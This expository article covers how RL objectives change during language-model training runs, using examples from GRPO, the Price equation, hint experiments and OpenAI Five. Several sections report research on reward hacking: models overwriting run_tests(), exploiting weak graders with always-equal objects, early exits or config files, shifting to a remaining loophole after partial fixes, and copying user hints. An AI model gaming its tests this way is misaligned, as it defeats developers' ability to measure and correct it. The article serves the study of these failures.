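# Nonstationary objectives within a single reinforcement-learning run

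## What a training step optimizes and what can change during a run

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, to improve its mathematics, programming, tool use and conversation. The literature calls the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. A step is one update of the policy's weights from a batch of scored attempts, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run.

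The standard formulas assume that the objective stays fixed throughout a run. In many large runs, however, developers add tasks, repair graders, raise length limits and reweight the mixture during training, and part of the mixture shifts without anyone changing it. An objective that changes during the run is called nonstationary. If a later checkpoint behaves differently from an earlier one, the cause could be the additional training, the changed objective or both, and it is hard to tell which from a single run.

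### One step

A step starts with a batch of tasks. Each task belongs to an environment, which is a family of tasks together with the tools the model may use and the grader that scores the result. The grader may be a set of unit tests, an answer key or another model. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares every attempt with the others at the same task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the comparison for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ is its group-relative advantage:

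$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy tries a programming task eight times, and two attempts pass the tests (reward 1) while six fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. The update makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failing ones less likely, with a cap on how far one update can push. The advantage doesn't depend on how an attempt passed, so if one solved the problem and the other altered the tests, both get +1.73. Altering the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend.

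The same number of training steps can represent quite different amounts of experience. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 attempts at each of 512 tasks and makes 16 weight updates from them before sampling again, while NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) makes four updates per round of sampling. Some recipes also discard uninformative tasks and sample more to replace them, and their reported step counts usually leave out this extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives five rounds of sampling per learning step as a typical ratio for such recipes. If the discard rate changes during a run, the amount of experience behind each step changes too.

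### The objective with a time index

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual objective: expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with the reward function, the weight of the penalty and the reference all constant. To describe a run whose objective changes, it is enough to put a time index on each part:

$$J_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_t(x,y)\big] - \beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref},t})$$

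Here $x$ is a task, $y$ an attempt at it, and $D_t$ the distribution of tasks at step $t$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference policy give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. Each update moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises $J_t$. Earlier objectives affect an update only through their effects on the current weights and the optimizer's running averages.

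Changing $D_t$ changes which tasks the policy trains on. If $R_t$ changes, the same output on the same task earns a different score, as happens when developers close a loophole in a set of unit tests. Raising $\beta_t$ increases the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Replacing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref},t}$ with the current policy resets the measured distance to zero, so the policy can move further without an immediate penalty. The penalty is averaged over tasks, so changing $D_t$ affects both what the policy is rewarded for and where it has to stay close to the reference. Some recipes, such as *DAPO*, drop the penalty by setting $\beta_t$ to zero.

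Other, less visible settings act through the same formula. Length limits are part of $R_t$. *DAPO* applies no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then a penalty that grows to a full point at 20,480, where generation stops. Raising such a limit lets long attempts succeed that would previously have been cut off. The sampling temperature, which sets how varied the attempts are, affects which behaviors get graded.

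The number of attempts matters too. A task that the policy solves 2% of the time yields at least one success in 28% of groups of 16 and in 48% of groups of 32, so doubling the group size moves training toward hard tasks although nobody has added one. *Scaling Up RL* made this very change, from 16 to 32 and later back. (GRPO also departs a little from $J_t$ as written, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks with very high or very low success rates.)

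### Changes that developers plan, changes they improvise, and changes nobody orders

Some schedules are set before the run begins. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the target difficulty of tasks changes linearly from 0.8 (easy) to 0.2 (hard) over the run. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training in stages that shift the proportions of reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks, lengthen the context and raise the difficulty. A schedule of this kind, called a curriculum, makes the result easier to interpret because it cannot depend on how the model behaved. Its effects are still confounded with the amount of training, because when difficulty rises at every step, any two checkpoints differ in both.

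More often, developers seem to adjust training as they go. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* calls the data mixture a "control surface". The team looked for the weakest behaviors at intermediate checkpoints, wrote data to address them, and reweighted or replaced datasets at each stage boundary. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported adding several environments that penalize behaviors such as privilege escalation, after staff saw them in early internal use. The effects of such changes can be hard to measure, because if developers step in when a behavior looks worst, some of the improvement that follows may be ordinary fluctuation back toward its usual level.

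Some changes are unintended, most clearly those caused by bugs. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward signal in a very small number of episodes, concentrated near the end of the run. In those episodes, $R_t$ depended on text that the developers had meant to leave unscored.

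Differences in speed between environments have a similar effect on $D_t$. Many systems generate attempts and update weights in parallel, and quick tasks come back first. At the start of a run with five kinds of task in *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026), function calling made up 20.5% of completed attempts against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles made up 5.7% against a target of 15%. The sampler then favored whichever domain had fallen behind, and by step 250 the average deviation from target was 0.027 percentage points. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* warns that if the trainer takes whatever finishes first, short, easy tasks fill the early batches and hard ones bunch up later, which amounts to an unintended curriculum.

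The most general cause of drift is the advantage formula. If all attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from the reward on tasks it always solves or never solves, and which tasks those are changes as it learns. In *TRiMS* (2026), groups with no successes made up more than half of the total early in training, and their share then declined. *DAPO* found that the share of fully solved tasks kept rising. It responded by discarding groups with all successes or all failures and sampling until the batch was full again. This keeps the number of informative tasks constant, but which tasks they are can still change.

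Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) state in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* that an environment's effective share of training is proportional to its nominal share times the fraction of its groups with mixed outcomes. Suppose two environments each have a nominal share of 50%, with groups of 16 attempts per task, and all tasks within an environment are equally hard. Early in the run, the policy solves tasks in the first environment 50% of the time and in the second 1% of the time. Nearly every group in the first is mixed, against 15% in the second, so the effective mix is about 87/13. Later, the success rates are 99% and 30%, and the effective mix is about 13/87, although the configuration file has not changed. If the second environment has a faulty grader, the policy's exposure to the fault has grown more than sixfold.

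Developers can counteract this with a quota. *MintAct* (2026), which trains an agent on mobile and desktop tasks, admits 32 mixed-outcome groups from each domain into every update, but if one domain stops producing them, the other fills its places after a bounded wait. Without a quota, developers would at least want a record of what the filter removed. Raj and colleagues could not reconstruct the effective mix of their runs because their logs did not identify the discarded groups.

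### Four readings of a difference between checkpoints

Suppose a policy tampers with unit tests in 2% of attempts at step 1,000 and in 6% at step 2,000. The policy may have become more capable, having previously failed to tamper as often only because it could not find the test files. A flawed reward that favored tampering from the start may have reinforced it for another thousand steps. The objective may have changed, for example because the developers added an environment at step 1,400 in which the tests sit in a writable folder. Or the measurement may have changed, with a more sensitive monitor detecting tampering that the old one missed.

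These interpretations can all be true at once, and the factors they describe influence one another. A hack that never succeeds earns no reward, so the model must be able to carry it out before exposure can have much effect. Changes in ability also change the effective mix, and therefore the objective.

A change in measurement is the easiest kind of change to overlook and, if the developers have kept the outputs, the easiest to check, by scoring both checkpoints' outputs the same way. Raj and colleagues found several such changes. On a test of answering questions from a passage in Indian languages, one of their later checkpoints scored 33.5 on exact match, compared with 32.0 for its predecessor, but the exact-match rule had become more permissive in between. F1, a measure of word overlap that the change did not affect, fell from 50.4 to 47.1. An earlier version of their analysis also used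 the wrong checkpoint as its baseline, and correcting this reduced an apparent gain of 40 points on a mathematics competition to 1.5.

Scores can also mislead when the scoring rule stays constant. In the same work, reinforcement learning raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by about 35 points. Roughly 95% of that gain was associated with the model more often putting its answer in the box that the scorer looks for. Accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. It is unknown whether the earlier unboxed answers were correct, so it is unclear how much the model's mathematics improved.

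### The composition effect

A measurement can change even when every scoring rule stays the same, because developers often track a rate averaged over whatever tasks the run is currently using. Suppose the policy hacks in 10% of attempts in environment A and 1% in environment B. If 20% of attempts come from A and 80% from B, the average hacking rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. If the mix changes to 50/50, the average rises to 5.5%, almost double, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

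Gaps of this size between task sets are realistic. The evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's o3 on two of its suites, RE-Bench (research engineering) and HCAST (a broader set of software tasks). It found reward hacks in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30%) and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7%). The overall rate is 3.9% if all runs are pooled, but 15.6% if the two suites are weighted equally. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) suggests that the rates differ because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though it also mentions that task difficulty and differences in the surrounding software may contribute.

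With $w_e$ for the share of environment $e$ and $h_e$ for its hack rate, and primes for the later checkpoint, any change in the average splits exactly into two sums:

$$\Delta \bar h = \sum_e (w'_e - w_e)\,h_e \;+\; \sum_e w'_e\,(h'_e - h_e)$$

The left-hand sum is the composition effect, and the right-hand sum is change within environments. The Price equation in evolutionary biology makes a related division. In the example, the left-hand sum is 2.7 points and the right-hand sum is zero. A held-out evaluation tests every checkpoint on the same tasks, which are kept out of training. This holds the shares constant, so the left-hand sum is zero. Reporting each environment's rate separately has much the same effect, provided the tasks within each environment don't change.

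Neither removes the new mix's effect on the weights. The 20/80 mix produces 28 hacks per thousand attempts, and the 50/50 mix produces 55. If the graders reward these hacks, the updates after the switch contain about twice as many examples of successful hacking, and a policy that was no worse at the switch may well be worse a thousand steps later, including on the held-out tasks. All environments train the same weights, so the effects spread across them. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that adjusting the training data proportions did not stop domains from interfering with one another.

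Raj and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions, but on no task that required extracting an answer from a passage. F1 on such tasks rose by 11.7 points in English and fell by 19.3 in Indian languages, where the share of answers written in English went from 9% to 92%. They hypothesize that this happened because an English answer could satisfy the rewards just as well, but the result comes from one run with one random seed. A held-out test measured the decline accurately, but attributing it to the training mix rather than to further training in general would require a fork, in which training continues from one checkpoint under two different objectives.

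## Small experiments in which the objective is known

The runs behind commercial models usually cost too much to repeat, and outsiders see little of their training schedules. In small experiments, researchers choose the objective and can rerun the training with one part changed. In some experiments from 2026, a behavior changed because the tasks or the grader differed, while in others it changed just as sharply even though the objective stayed the same.

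### The Price equation and trait hitchhiking

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for how much a behavior changes in one step. They use "trait" for any property that a scoring function $s(x,y)$ can measure in a task $x$ and an attempt $y$. For a yes-or-no trait such as tampering with tests, $s$ is 1 or 0. If $\Pr_t(x,y)$ is the probability at step $t$ of drawing task $x$ and getting attempt $y$, the trait's average level is

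$$T_t = \mathbb{E}_{\Pr_t}[s_t]$$

An update makes some attempts likelier and others less likely. The weighting function $\omega_t(x,y) = \Pr_{t+1}(x,y)/\Pr_t(x,y)$ is the ratio of new probability to old, so $\omega_t = 1.2$ means that an attempt has become 20% likelier. Probabilities sum to one before and after the update, so the average of $\omega_t$ under the old probabilities is 1. (This assumes that the update gives no probability to attempts that had none before.) An average under the new policy equals an average under the old one with each attempt weighted by $\omega_t$. If $\Delta s_t$ is the change in an attempt's own score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average under the old probabilities, the trait's new level is

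$$T_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,(s_t + \Delta s_t)]$$

Subtracting the old level $T_t$ gives the change. Because $\omega_t$ averages 1, the difference between $\mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_t]$ and $T_t$ is the covariance of $\omega_t$ and $s_t$, and so

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t]$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update favors attempts with more of the trait. Suppose a policy tampers with tests in 10% of attempts, and an update makes every tampering attempt 1.2 times as likely. The average of $\omega s$ is 0.12 and the product of the two averages is 1 × 0.10, so the covariance is 0.02, which matches the rise in the tampering rate from 10% to 12%.

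The other term, transmission, is the change in the score of the same attempt between checkpoints. It is zero for a trait read off the output, because a given text either contains tampering or doesn't, whichever checkpoint produced it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, because training may change how the model represents a concept. It is also nonzero if the researchers change the scoring rule between checkpoints, as happened with the loosened exact-match rule that Raj and colleagues found.

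In the equation, the reward affects a trait only through $\omega$, so a trait that isn't itself rewarded will still spread if it tends to occur in attempts that earn reward for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this effect "trait hitchhiking". Their biological precedent is the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes for tameness alone and within a few generations had some with floppy ears and curled tails.

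One toy simulation had 512 tasks with 16 possible actions each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and some actions also carried a label that had no effect on the reward. Training made the label more common when it was initially more frequent among high-quality actions, and rarer when it was initially more frequent among low-quality ones. The reward function was identical in all cases, so a side behavior can rise or fall even under a correct, unchanging reward, depending on what it happened to correlate with at the start.

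For traits of this kind, the equation always holds, because the average of $\omega s$ is the trait's level at the next step. A match between the equation's estimates and direct measurements therefore confirms that the sampling worked, but doesn't test a theory of how models learn. Computing $\omega$ also requires both checkpoints, so the method can't predict an update before it happens, which is why Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting.

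### One grader and six kinds of hint

Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model from Alibaba, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four answer options. In five of the six conditions, each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." These five differed only in how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. The sixth condition had no hints. The reward was always 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, regardless of the hint.

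Each run lasted 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, with eight attempts at each question. The team ran every condition with three random seeds, and for a given seed all six conditions used the same questions in the same order.

To measure how much wrong hints influenced the model, the team presented each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They took the rate at which the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted the rate at which it chose that option when the hint suggested the other wrong option. The subtraction corrects for chance agreement, since a model that is bad at arithmetic will sometimes choose the hinted option anyway. The result is 0 if hints make no difference and 1 if the model always copies them.

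| Training hints correct | Average reward from always copying | Influence of wrong hints after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | n/a | Near 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | Near 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | Near 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | Near 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | Near 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | Near 1 |

The middle column, which follows from the design, may explain why the results split where they did. Guessing among four options earns an average reward of 0.25. A hint that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, so copying it earns no more than guessing, while copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much. A model that was better at arithmetic would presumably need more reliable hints before copying became the easier way to earn reward.

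The only part of the time-indexed objective that differed between conditions was the task distribution $D$; the reward function was the same. All six conditions started from the same model, so the experiment is a six-way fork. Each condition ran for 100 updates, so the number of updates can't explain the difference between values near 0 and values near 1. No condition switched hints partway, so the experiment didn't test whether a model that had learned to copy would stop if its hints became unreliable, or how quickly.

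More training under one objective does not always strengthen a trait further. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool identifies in the network. They trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, so that the transmission term would be exactly zero. Features that initially correlated positively with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. These shifts leveled off after three to five steps, though accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

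### Adding up two environments

The Price equation gives the total change in a trait but doesn't divide it among the environments that caused it. For that, suppose that a step on environment A alone would raise a trait by 0.02, and that a step on environment B alone would lower it by 0.01. Both numbers refer to the trait's level on the same held-out tasks. With half of training from each environment, the expected change per step is

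$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times (-0.01) = +0.005$$

If the developers then move to 20% A and 80% B, it becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.02 + 0.8 \times (-0.01) = -0.004$$

A trait that starts at 10% would reach 30% after 40 steps of the even mix and drop back to 14% after 40 steps of the new one, even though the environments and graders stay the same. Someone who saw only the checkpoints might conclude that training first instills the trait and later removes it, or that the developers noticed the trait and penalized it. The direction reverses when A's share falls below one third, so a small change to the mix near that point can turn a rising trait into a falling one.

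The addition relies on a small-step approximation. Let $u_e$ be the change in the weights $\theta$ that environment $e$ would cause by itself, and $w_e$ its share of training. If the combined step is the weighted sum of these changes, and is small enough for the trait's level to respond along a straight line, then

$$\Delta T \approx \nabla T(\theta) \cdot \sum_e w_e u_e = \sum_e w_e c_e, \qquad c_e = \nabla T(\theta) \cdot u_e$$

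The 0.02 and −0.01 are the values of $c_e$. They depend on the current weights $\theta$, so they hold for a short stretch of training at most. A rate can't rise by 0.02 per step for more than 50 steps, and in practice the push fades earlier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this under GRPO. The update to a behavior's log-weight is

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A$$

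where $\pi$ is the fraction of attempts that show the behavior, $\bar A$ is their mean advantage, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that sets the size of the response. (Here $\theta$ is one behavior's log-weight, not the whole set of weights.) A rare behavior gets a weak push because few attempts contain it. A nearly universal one also gets a weak push, because advantages are relative to the group, and there is little left to compare it with.

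*Beam Model Technical Report* fitted $\kappa\eta$ on a single run and then used the formula to predict how much each component of the reward would improve in 318 post-training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, which leaves about 38% of the variance unexplained. That is still good for a formula with one fitted constant, and it was better than predicting from how often the starting model could succeed in several tries.

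Other features of real training also interfere with the addition. After a switch, the optimizer's running averages still contain some of the old mix's influence. Most optimizers rescale gradients, and many recipes cap the size of an update, so doubling an environment's share may not double its effect. The formula therefore has to use effective shares, which drift during a run.

Training in one environment can also change the push from another. A technique that the policy learns in A may start to earn reward in B, which changes $c_B$ even though B's tasks and grader stay the same. If the policy can tell the two environments apart, it may learn the trait for A-like tasks and its opposite for B-like ones. The result on held-out tasks then depends on which environment those tasks resemble.

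The approximation is least accurate for behaviors that are still very rare. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents in a small artificial world, where they had to learn to switch to a new action after their own attempts failed. Whether they learned it depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to contain a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training strengthened the old habits, while above it the agents found the new action and applied it widely. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. If environment A is the only place where a new behavior can succeed, cutting A's share from 50% to 20% removes 60% of the chances to discover it. The policy might then never learn the behavior, whereas the linear formula would predict only slower growth.

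The exact threshold probably doesn't apply to other settings. The fitted relationship covered 13 training recipes. It predicted a left-out recipe that lay between the others but failed on lower learning rates and new model sizes. The more general warning is that luck can make two runs with identical schedules produce different results.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for larger runs called Trait Selection Decomposition. The Price equation can establish that a trait spread because the attempts containing it became likelier. The new framework is meant to separate and measure the training pressures that made them likelier, and the team tested it across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related behavior, argues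 that developers need this to intervene on the cause of a misaligned trait, and that most discussion of why traits spread has so far been qualitative.

### A sudden change under a fixed objective

A behavior can be rare at one checkpoint and common at the next even if the developers changed nothing in between. This happened in one set of runs with Qwen3-4B, a larger model than the one in the hint experiment.

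The researchers trained the model on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checked each solution. They deliberately left a loophole in the environment that let the model replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests(). The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. The tasks, reward and loophole stayed the same throughout the 200 steps of training. In every run the researchers observed, hacks came to outnumber honest solutions within about 80 to 100 steps.

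After training, the model hacked in about 79% of attempts on the evaluation problems. In another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The evaluation varied the name of the test function, so the model hadn't just learned to type one particular name. Models trained the same way without the loophole hacked in about 0% of attempts. The behavior therefore requires both the loophole and more than the first few dozen steps of training.

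Simple arithmetic shows how steady pressure can produce such a late jump. Consider a basic model of selection in which one behavior has a constant advantage over the alternatives, so that its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by the same amount at every step. A rate of 0.09% corresponds to log-odds of about −7. With a rise of 0.08 per step (a figure chosen for illustration, not fitted to these runs), the rate develops as follows:

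| Step | Log-odds | Rate of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.0 | 0.09% |
| 40 | −3.8 | 2% |
| 60 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 80 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 100 | +1.0 | 73% |

The rate rises about 2 percentage points in the first 40 steps and 63 in the last 40, though the pressure is the same throughout. A developer who had added a new environment at step 60 might wrongly blame it for the faster rise. Readers of published trends across checkpoints of a large model, such as OpenAI's o3, could make the same mistake or the opposite one. Plotting log-odds instead of rates helps somewhat, because constant pressure of this kind then produces a straight line and a change in pressure produces a bend. But in the formula in *Beam Model Technical Report*, the pressure itself depends on how common the behavior is, so even a bend doesn't prove that the objective changed.

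Two attempts to suppress the hacking used a monitor that identified every hack correctly. One subtracted a penalty from the reward for each hack, and the other screened hacks out so that they had no influence on the update. The penalty kept hacking at about 0%. Screening let it rise to 0.9%, although no hack ever contributed to training, which looks a lot like hitchhiking. A correct solution that also overwrote the tests didn't count as a hack, so it passed the screen and kept its reward. Overwriting attempts continued to grow, and a few outright hacks came with them.

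Chance also affected these results. When the penalty relied on a monitor that was right only 90% of the time, hacking averaged 15% across three runs but took over in just one of them. A developer who ran the schedule once would have seen either a success or a failure, and neither would have been typical of the schedule.

### Changing the grader partway through

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, let a model learn to hack under a fixed objective, then continued training several copies of it, each under a different grader. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 competitive programming problems. The reward came from a grader they call the proxy, an incomplete set of tests with three weaknesses. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail, or add a configuration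 file that interferes with the testing tool. A complete set of tests, the gold grader, measured whether solutions worked but gave no reward during this phase. The team counted an attempt as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold tests.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues also showed the model the same set of hacked solutions and asked it whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what mechanism would allow that. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers got at least a 4. Beigi and colleagues call the underlying ability PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title. In this setting, it means recognizing that a solution is wrong, that it will pass anyway, and why.

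The proxy stayed the same, and the share of solutions that passed it rose to 86%, while the share that passed the gold tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. The hacking rate exceeded 25% at about step 164 and approached a ceiling of 65%. The probe score rose earlier, crossing 35% at about step 124. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts, those with high probe scores hacked in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same low hacking rate when one is about to start hacking much more often, even though the objective has not changed.

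The probe score also tracked misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. A straight-line fit explained 77% of the variation between checkpoints. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that two quantities that both rise during a run will correlate even if they are unconnected. They point out that the probe score rose about 45 steps before the misalignment did. That order rules out misalignment as the cause of the higher score, but a third factor could have raised the score first and the misalignment later.

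At about step 180, when hacking was at 40% and the probe score was 0.74, the team made the copies and changed their graders without telling the model. Three of the copies trained under a proxy with two of its three weaknesses fixed. Within 60 steps, hacking in each copy had concentrated on the remaining weakness. The rates were 61% for the always-equal object, 54% for the configuration file and 49% for the early exit, and the surviving method made up 85% to 91% of all hacks in each copy. The model's answers about that method improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of the method increased. Closing some loopholes redirected the hacking but did little to reduce it. A developer who monitored only the two repaired weaknesses would have seen an apparently successful fix.

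In another copy, the gold tests supplied the reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the share of solutions that passed both graders recovered toward 49%. All the copies came from one checkpoint, so the fall is an effect of the new grader and not of further training. But the probe score barely moved, ending at 0.71, compared with 0.78 in a copy that continued under the original proxy and 0.73 in one where all three weaknesses had been fixed. Only random rewards lowered it much, to about 0.15 over 70 steps.

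The team then returned a gold-trained copy to the original, hackable proxy after 80 steps. Hacking rose from 3% back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps to reach 25% the first time. Beigi and colleagues conclude that correct rewards suppress the use of exploits but leave the ability intact, which they consider consistent with the fast return.

The return was fast partly because hacking was already at 3%. In the constant-pressure model above, going from 3% to 25% takes about 40% as many steps as going from 0.09% to 25%. If the trained model had also begun at 0.09%, the higher starting rate alone would predict a return in about 66 steps. The return took only 22, so something besides the leftover hacking probably sped it up, though the calculation is rough and the true initial rate may have been different.

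It is also debatable how worrying a high probe score is. A careful code reviewer should be able to spot a solution that passes weak tests without solving the problem, and Beigi and colleagues note that this ability can serve honest work as well as hacking. They also found that it plays some part in the hacking. When they removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal activity, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy measured without the flawed tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But ordinary failures increased, so the intervention didn't turn hacks into working solutions.

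The copy trained on random rewards could help test the explanation. Its hacking rate had fallen to between 4% and 7%, close to that of the gold-trained copy, but its probe score had also dropped. If it were trained on the hackable proxy again and took much longer than 22 steps to resume hacking, that would suggest that the retained ability causes the rebound. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because random rewards may also have damaged the model in other ways.

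## OpenAI Five: ten months of changes and a second run without them

The small experiments changed one part of the objective and kept the rest constant. In contrast, the game, the network and the objective all changed while OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 between June 2018 and April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero, which grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, and a game takes about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) treats the ten months as a single training run despite these changes. OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, in the final version of the game.

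The policy played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against earlier versions of itself. Its opponents therefore improved as it did, so the task got harder even in weeks when the developers changed nothing.

### What the developers changed

Something changed about every two weeks. Some changes came from the developers' own experiments, and others from Valve, the game's publisher, which kept updating the rules. The developers also started with a simplified game and added its features piece by piece. Berner and colleagues note that they did this as ordinary engineering practice and weren't trying to build a curriculum. These are some of the changes they list (an iteration is 32 weight updates):

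| Date | Iteration | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 17–18, 2018 | 82,000–84,000 | Game version 7.19; one courier per team |
| Aug 26, 2018 | 91,000 | Main layer doubled, taking the network from 44 to 157 million parameters |
| Sep 27, 2018 | 124,000 | Support for more heroes |
| Nov 28, 2018 | 186,000 | New item, Divine Rapier |
| Dec 14, 2018 | 197,000 | Policy takes over "buyback", paying to revive a dead hero |
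| Dec 20, 2018 | 203,000 | Game version 7.20, with a changed map |
| Apr 5, 2019 | 220,000 | Game version 7.21 |

The team reversed some of its changes. According to OpenAI (2019), it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, then went back to 17 because the new ones weren't improving fast enough. Separate trials of training settings such as the learning rate would have cost too much, so the developers tried new values inside the main run, usually when progress had stalled, and undid some of them later. Any progress that resumed after such a change might have resumed without it.

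Accounts give different starting dates for the run. OpenAI (2018) traced the weights it was using in August 2018 back to June 9, through six revisions of the system, whereas Berner and colleagues date the run from June 30.

### Surgery

Many of these changes altered the shape of the network, so the old weights no longer fitted. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too slow and expensive, so the developers used the old weights to build a network of the new shape that played equally well. They called this "surgery".

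The simplest case is a new input, such as the time until certain neutral creatures appear. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the new input's weight starts at zero, the sum doesn't change, and neither do the action probabilities. Training then moves the weight away from zero if the input is useful.

To add units inside the network, the developers gave them random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so the new units didn't affect the next layer at first. The incoming weights were random because identical units would receive identical updates and never learn different things.

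When the developers doubled the size of the main layer in August 2018, they could keep the policy only approximately the same. That layer feeds back into itself at every step of the game, so new units with random weights would disturb the old ones, and new units with zero weights would all stay identical. The developers settled for small random weights, the largest they could use without a noticeable loss of skill.

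After each surgery, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust to the model's new shape before the weights were updated.

Changes to the game itself were harder, because the same action could now have different consequences. Where possible, the developers introduced a new feature in a small share of games and then raised the share to 100%, slowing the increase if skill fell. They had learned to do this after giving the policy full control of buyback all at once. At first, the policy used buyback worse than the hand-written rule had. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped.

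An exact surgery leaves the policy's behavior unchanged, so any behavioral difference in a later checkpoint must come from the training that followed. But that training took place under the new conditions, and no copy of the policy kept training under the old ones. The list of changes also omits surgeries that the developers reversed after training failed.

### Team spirit and the time horizon

The policy earned reward for winning and for many smaller achievements, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower. The developers chose these rewards at the start and later made only minor adjustments. They did change how heroes shared the reward and how far into the future it counted.

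A setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, controlled the sharing. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Gaining 100 gold is worth a reward of 0.6. At $\tau = 0.3$, the hero who takes the gold receives 0.456 and each teammate receives 0.036. At $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.12, so a hero's reward no longer depends on which of them takes the gold. The team's total is 0.6 in both cases. This example leaves out two adjustments, one for the opposing team's reward and one for the stage of the game.

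The developers wanted to end at $\tau = 1$, because only the team can win. They started lower so that each hero got a clearer signal about its own actions. In small test runs, $\tau = 0$ gave the fastest progress at first, but 0.5 overtook it as the agents improved.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determined how much future reward counted. A reward $k$ decisions ahead has its value multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon in seconds of game time:

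$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. The original run went from a horizon of 60 seconds to one of 840. A reward five minutes away counted for about 0.7% of its full value under the first and 70% under the second. Giving up gold now for a stronger position later was therefore a poor choice under the early objective and could be a good one under the late objective.

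| Setting | Original run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
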